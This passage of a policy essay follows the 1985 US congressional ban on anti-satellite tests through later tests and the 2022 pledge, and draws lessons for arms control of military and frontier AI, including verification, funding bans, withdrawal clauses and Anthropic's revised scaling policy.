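The ban could still have helped the pause to last. A Soviet test in 1987 would have freed Reagan to resume American ones, which gave Gorbachev a reason to turn Zavalishin down. The White House similarly predicted that the Soviets would refrain as long as doing so served their purposes "by tying our hands". If that had been their main reason, they should have felt freer to test after 1988, when the ban lapsed and the American missile was gone, but they still made no interception test. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because by then they had no American missile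 to answer and wanted arms agreements for other reasons. There is a better case that American tests encouraged Soviet development, as Kontakt suggests.

### The tests that followed

Bateman writes that after the Soviet collapse the United States continued research on anti-satellite weapons and missile defense at a much reduced level. China, which had not taken part in the restraint of the 1980s, destroyed one of its own satellites in January 2007. Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy* reports that the test produced more than 3,500 trackable fragments, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own satellites, ending a pause of more than 22 years.

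The American shot used a Standard Missile-3, a missile-defense interceptor. Halting one dedicated anti-satellite weapon had not kept the capability from returning, because missile defenses need much the same rockets, sensors and guidance. As a rule of thumb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), a missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometers across the Earth can lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometers. A satellite can be the easier target because it follows a predictable path.

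India destroyed a satellite in 2019. In March 2021 Bateman wrote that Russia had carried out no debris-producing test since the Cold War, although the Secure World Foundation lists possible exceptions in 1994 and 2019. Russia definitely carried out such a test in November 2021, when it destroyed one of its own satellites. The test created more than 1,800 trackable fragments, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules.

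### The 2022 pledge

The Russian test prompted the United States to restrain itself again. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the country would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles.

| | 1985 ban | 2022 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Congress, over the President's objections | The administration, with Pentagon support |
| Form | Funding ban, renewed yearly | Statement of policy |
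| Scope | Tests of one missile against objects in space | Direct-ascent missile tests that destroy an object in orbit |
| Condition | Lapsed if the Soviets tested | None stated |
| Main motive | Preventing an arms race | Preventing debris |
| Followers | None; the Soviet pledge came first | 37 other countries by January 2025 |

The 2022 pledge is broader than the 1985 ban because it covers every direct-ascent missile, but narrower because it allows a deliberate near miss. It is also easier to revoke, since any administration can drop it, while Reagan could not lift the ban himself. In 1986 he threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

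In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same commitment. Only four countries have ever carried out the kind of test the pledge rules out, and two of them, China and Russia, voted against the resolution. The number of countries that later made the pledge, 37, is therefore a poor measure of how much testing it prevented.

Critics at the UN have called the pledge insufficient. In talks in July 2026 some governments wanted to make a ban on debris-producing tests legally binding, while others objected that a focus on testing ignored development, deployment, use and weapons based in space. Some American officials are wary of too much restriction. In May 2025 a Pentagon official warned Congress against treaties or standards "that constrain our freedom of action", though without naming the pledge. A military planner could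 also argue that it is hard to trust a weapon that has never been tested destructively.

The Secure World Foundation defends the pledge by arguing that destructive missiles are poor weapons anyway. The victim can tell at once who fired, the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite in a large network achieves little. The foundation adds that the pledge still allows the United States to develop such missiles and even use them in a war. These points suggest that the pledge is easy to keep, but they also support the complaint that it restrains little besides debris. The pledge is well designed as a measure against debris, because a cloud of fragments is very hard to hide.

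### Where the pledge stands in late 2026

The pledge appears to remain American policy, but Washington no longer promotes it much. In October 2026 the Lowy Institute treated it as still in effect, but noted that the United States had not included it among the seven proposals for responsible behavior it gave a UN working group in July. Congress has not made it law. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote in December 2022, but these lapsed within weeks, and no one introduced a bill to make the pledge binding in the next two Congresses.

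Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, according to *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2026). He did not say whether they destroy targets physically or interfere with them electronically. In October China fired a weapon from a satellite, reportedly at a missile launched from Earth. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space.

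It is unclear whether the Chinese weapon worked. *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that it left no dangerous debris. China has made no promise that such a test would break, and even the American pledge would have allowed it, because the weapon did not climb from the ground to destroy something in orbit. Andropov's 1983 promise not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons of any type into space came closer to covering what both countries are now doing.

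## What can the episode show about arms control for AI?

The episode shows that a legislature can halt a weapon its president wants without waiting for a treaty. It is a weaker guide to limiting the most advanced AI, because Congress acted by withholding public money, and private companies pay for most of the development of such AI. Writers on AI have cited anti-satellite restraint as a success, but they tend to leave out Congress and overstate Soviet restraint.

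### How AI writers have used the case

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) lists debris-causing anti-satellite weapons, along with neutron bombs and some bayonets, as cases of mutual restraint without a formal agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) says that both superpowers tacitly decided not to pursue the weapons and "canceled their programs in the 1980s". Its summary table dates the restraint to the 1970s and 1980s, describes it as a norm against deployment and rates it successful, though now under threat.

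The record supports only part of this. The United States did cancel its missile in 1988, but the Soviet Union approved new anti-satellite programs in 1984 and 1985 and put an upgraded interceptor into service in 1991. There was also no norm against deployment in the 1970s, since each country had an anti-satellite weapon in service for part of that decade. Both countries did eventually stop shooting at satellites, but they refrained at the same time only after the Solwind test. Brundage and colleagues make a smaller claim, which holds up if it refers to tests and not to possession.

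"Tacit" is also a slightly misleading word for what happened. The two governments had no agreement, but each side stated its terms in public, Andropov to visiting senators and Congress in a statute. The American half was a domestic fight over spending, in which Congress imposed the ban over the President's opposition. A reader who knows the case only from the AI literature would miss this and conclude that rival governments can come to an understanding without a treaty.

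Little work on AI appears to discuss the congressional ban itself. Scharre and Lamberth's account of anti-satellite restraint mentions the 2022 pledge but not the ban. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviews how agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement provide for their own end. The ban falls outside that survey because it was a clause in a national spending law.

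In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that states delayed or abandoned, Matthijs Maas suggests why people overlook cases like this. People remember terrible weapons and failed treaties better than weapons that nobody built. When they do notice an abandoned technology, they often assume that it was never viable and that states would otherwise have raced to develop it. Maas's long list of examples runs from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft but does not include the congressional ban.

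The ASM-135 is easy to misread in this way. Its cost and limited reach make it look doomed from the start, yet the administration still wanted to test it in 1987. There is also an opposite danger, which Maas's essay covers more briefly. Someone looking for restraint may count programs that ended mostly for lack of money or, like the Soviet interceptor, had not ended.

### The test of desirability and feasibility

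Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible. They judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. Feasibility depends on whether it is clear what is banned, whether states can comply and can check that others do, and how many states must agree. Brundage and colleagues give much the same conditions.

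The ASM-135 had limited military value. It could destroy the satellites that tracked American warships, but it could reach only low orbits, and the Air Force never fought hard for it. It would have killed nobody directly, so its horribleness lay mostly in the reason it might give each side to strike first in a crisis. The White House and the House majority weighed the weapon's value against that risk differently. Scharre and Lamberth write about a state's calculation, which works well enough when its government is united. In 1985 the US government was divided, and Congress was able to impose the ban because it controlled the money.

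The 1985 ban drew an unusually clear line, because a shot at an orbiting object either happens or does not. Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans usually work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The 1985 ban held even though it prohibited only such shots and allowed almost everything else, including flights aimed at stars. They explain similar exceptions by arguing that complicated rules are easier to keep in peacetime and when only two parties are involved, which probably applies here too.

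The Air Force could also obey the ban easily, since it is hard to shoot down a satellite by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts such cases with the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and Germany held back at first, but restraint collapsed after German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940.

Each side could watch for the other's tests with its own radars, which was enough to verify a ban that did not cover stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth note that several successful treaties also relied on national intelligence for verification. Only two states were involved, the minimum for mutual restraint, and the pause in shots at satellites ended when a third country, China, carried one out in 2007.

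The ban therefore does very well on feasibility and moderately on desirability, so the framework correctly predicts that it would hold. This supports the framework only weakly, because Scharre and Lamberth use anti-satellite restraint as one of the historical successes that illustrate it. The framework is also better at explaining why the pause lasted than why it began.

### How the ban compares with limits on AI

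The episode's lessons for AI depend largely on which kind of AI one wants to limit. Governments buy military AI, which includes autonomous weapons and systems that help commanders choose targets. Companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mainly for civilian customers.

| | 1985 ban | Military AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the forbidden act? | Yes, by radar | Often not | They can see data centers, but not what runs in them |
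| Who pays? | The government | Largely governments | Mostly private companies |
| Who must hold back? | Two states | Many states | Several companies and their governments |
| Does progress need the forbidden act? | Yes, to prove the weapon works | Depends on the act | Partly |
| Can restraint lapse if a rival proceeds? | Yes, after a Soviet test | Yes, if anyone notices | Yes, but perhaps too late |

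The hardest problem in limiting military AI is that outsiders can't easily see it. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a guided bomb with advanced software can look the same as one without it, and that a government could install forbidden software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, such as the size of armed drones or how an autonomous ship behaves near other vessels. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the 1987 nuclear treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, but that no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

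Frontier models are somewhat easier to monitor because training them takes large numbers of specialized chips. Brundage and colleagues note that inspectors can count these chips, and that each can perform a known maximum number of operations per second. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying how chips are used need not be harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already managed. That preparation is substantial, and includes developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly. The 1985 ban required no such preparation because the radars already existed.

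The source of the money matters even more. Congress could write a clause like section 8097 for a military AI project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and a spending law could forbid spending such money on a particular kind of system. But the companies would only lose a customer. To stop them from training a model, Congress would have to forbid private conduct, which takes a legal definition, penalties and an agency to enforce them. A funding ban needs little enforcement, since the Air Force could not test a missile without money.

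Spending laws also gave Congress a tactical advantage. The ban was one sentence in a law that financed much of the government, so Reagan could not veto the ban without rejecting the rest of the law. Congress could also attach rules for AI companies to a spending law, but passing them would not be enough on its own.

Scharre and Lamberth expect military AI to spread to many actors because so much of the technology is civilian. Frontier development is more concentrated. They noted in 2022 that a few companies and countries controlled important steps in making advanced chips, which had let the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. They also warned that cutting off a country can push it to build its own industry.

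Arms control for AI would have to limit training or use rather than testing. The test ban hurt the ASM-135 because only shots at targets could show that it worked. Banning tests of AI models would be a mistake, since testing is one way developers find out whether a model is dangerous. Finke examines a cap on compute, the computing power used to train a model, and expects progress to continue under it because developers would still find better data and algorithms. The cap would therefore have to tighten over time to have the same effect. Even a test ban can fail to stop a weapon, since the upgraded Soviet interceptor entered service without a known interception test.

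### Letting restraint lapse

Section 8097 would have released the United States from the ban once the President certified that the Soviet Union had conducted a test. Conditions like this are also useful for AI, because they let a government hold back without committing to do so regardless of what its rivals do. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organization would work out the conditions under which the limits could safely be relaxed. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

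Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and members would need to react in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because countries have used such clauses in contentious ways. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many of the treaty's members still do not recognize it.

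A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It may still be long for AI, since Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Congress did not need a notice period in 1985, because one Soviet test of an existing weapon, though alarming, would not have changed the military balance much before the Americans could resume their own tests.

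### The case for the precedent

Congress stopped the American tests even though Reagan considered a comprehensive ban unverifiable and contrary to the national interest, the superpowers had no agreement on the subject, and the American weapon had just hit its target. It cut off funding for one act that everyone could see, so it did not have to agree with Moscow on what counted as an anti-satellite weapon or arrange inspections. The funding cutoff was probably the main reason the program ended when it did.

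Many current proposals for AI start with a treaty. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have every member promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "by any means". Its opening article is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be the right goal, but the 1985 ban suggests that a country can take a narrower first step alone, even if its president opposes it.

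A law can also be more convincing than a president's promise. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method they discuss is tying hands, which means making a promise damaging to break. They worry that officials' intentions may change, especially once those officials have overwhelming power. The 1985 ban partly addressed this kind of problem, because Reagan could not lift it himself and it outlasted a change of defense secretary. But it constrained the executive much more than the country, since Congress could have dropped it at the next renewal.

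A national law can matter to rivals even though private companies lead AI development. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments may treat American companies as part of American power, whatever the companies' real ties to the US government. Chinese military researchers did so with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go.

### The case against it

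The most serious objection is that Congress stopped a weapon few people badly wanted. Maas names several conditions that seem to have helped past unilateral restraint: a long and uncertain path to the technology with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. The ASM-135 met the first two. It had no civilian use, the Air Force ran the whole program, and production was still years away when the ban began. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and no single institution controls the field. Maas therefore thinks restraint is less likely for AI, though worth studying as a backup.

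Lamberth and Scharre cite a broader reason for doubt. James Morrow studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare". His finding counts for less here because he studied conduct in wartime, while Congress banned a peacetime test. Morrow also found that reciprocity was the key to compliance, and the 1985 ban made reciprocity an explicit condition. However, there is little sign that the ban changed Soviet behavior.

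The stakes may also be different in kind. The repeated game that can explain the freeze of the 1980s depends on the victim of cheating being able to retaliate. Patell and Guest warn that a country with a decisive lead in AI might no longer care how others responded. The game can include this possibility. Let *q* be the chance that a cheater gets so far ahead that its rival can never answer, in which case it earns 4 points in every later round instead of 1. With 3 points a round for mutual restraint, holding back is worthwhile only if

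3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + *w*(1 + 3*q*) / (1 − *w*),

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ 1 / (3(1 − *q*)),

where *w* is again the weight a side gives to the next round. If *q* is zero, the threshold is one third, as before. If *q* is one half, the threshold doubles to two thirds. Once *q* reaches two thirds, no weight below 1 is enough, and both sides should race.

An anti-satellite missile could not have ended the Cold War rivalry, so *q* was close to zero in 1985. Nobody knows what *q* is for AI. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, partly because the leader would also have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. But a government can be tempted without being certain that *q* is high, and it may fear that its rival believes *q* is high.

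The ban did not permanently prevent the United States from gaining an anti-satellite capability, because missile-defense interceptors later provided one. This problem would be worse with general-purpose AI, because work on civilian products can also advance military uses.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The AI company Anthropic tried a form of unilateral restraint in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it "cannot commit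 to following" alone.

The company's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This describes the problem reasonably, but it also suits a company that profits from going ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, that is a reason for a legislature to act.

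Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to keep the risks from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, points out that earlier versions warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old policy was therefore closer to conditional restraint than its reputation suggested.

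The new policy is also conditional, but the default has changed, and Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. If it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make that argument and it has not yet matched their safety. In 1985 the United States had to hold back until the President certified that the Soviets had tested, so it could not go ahead while unsure about its rival. Anthropic may continue when it is unsure, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

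In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) also reported that it was far less clear than it had expected when a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Congress had no such difficulty in telling whether a weapon had been tested against "an object in space". A cap on training compute would come closer to that clarity, but as Finke concedes, compute is only a proxy for danger.
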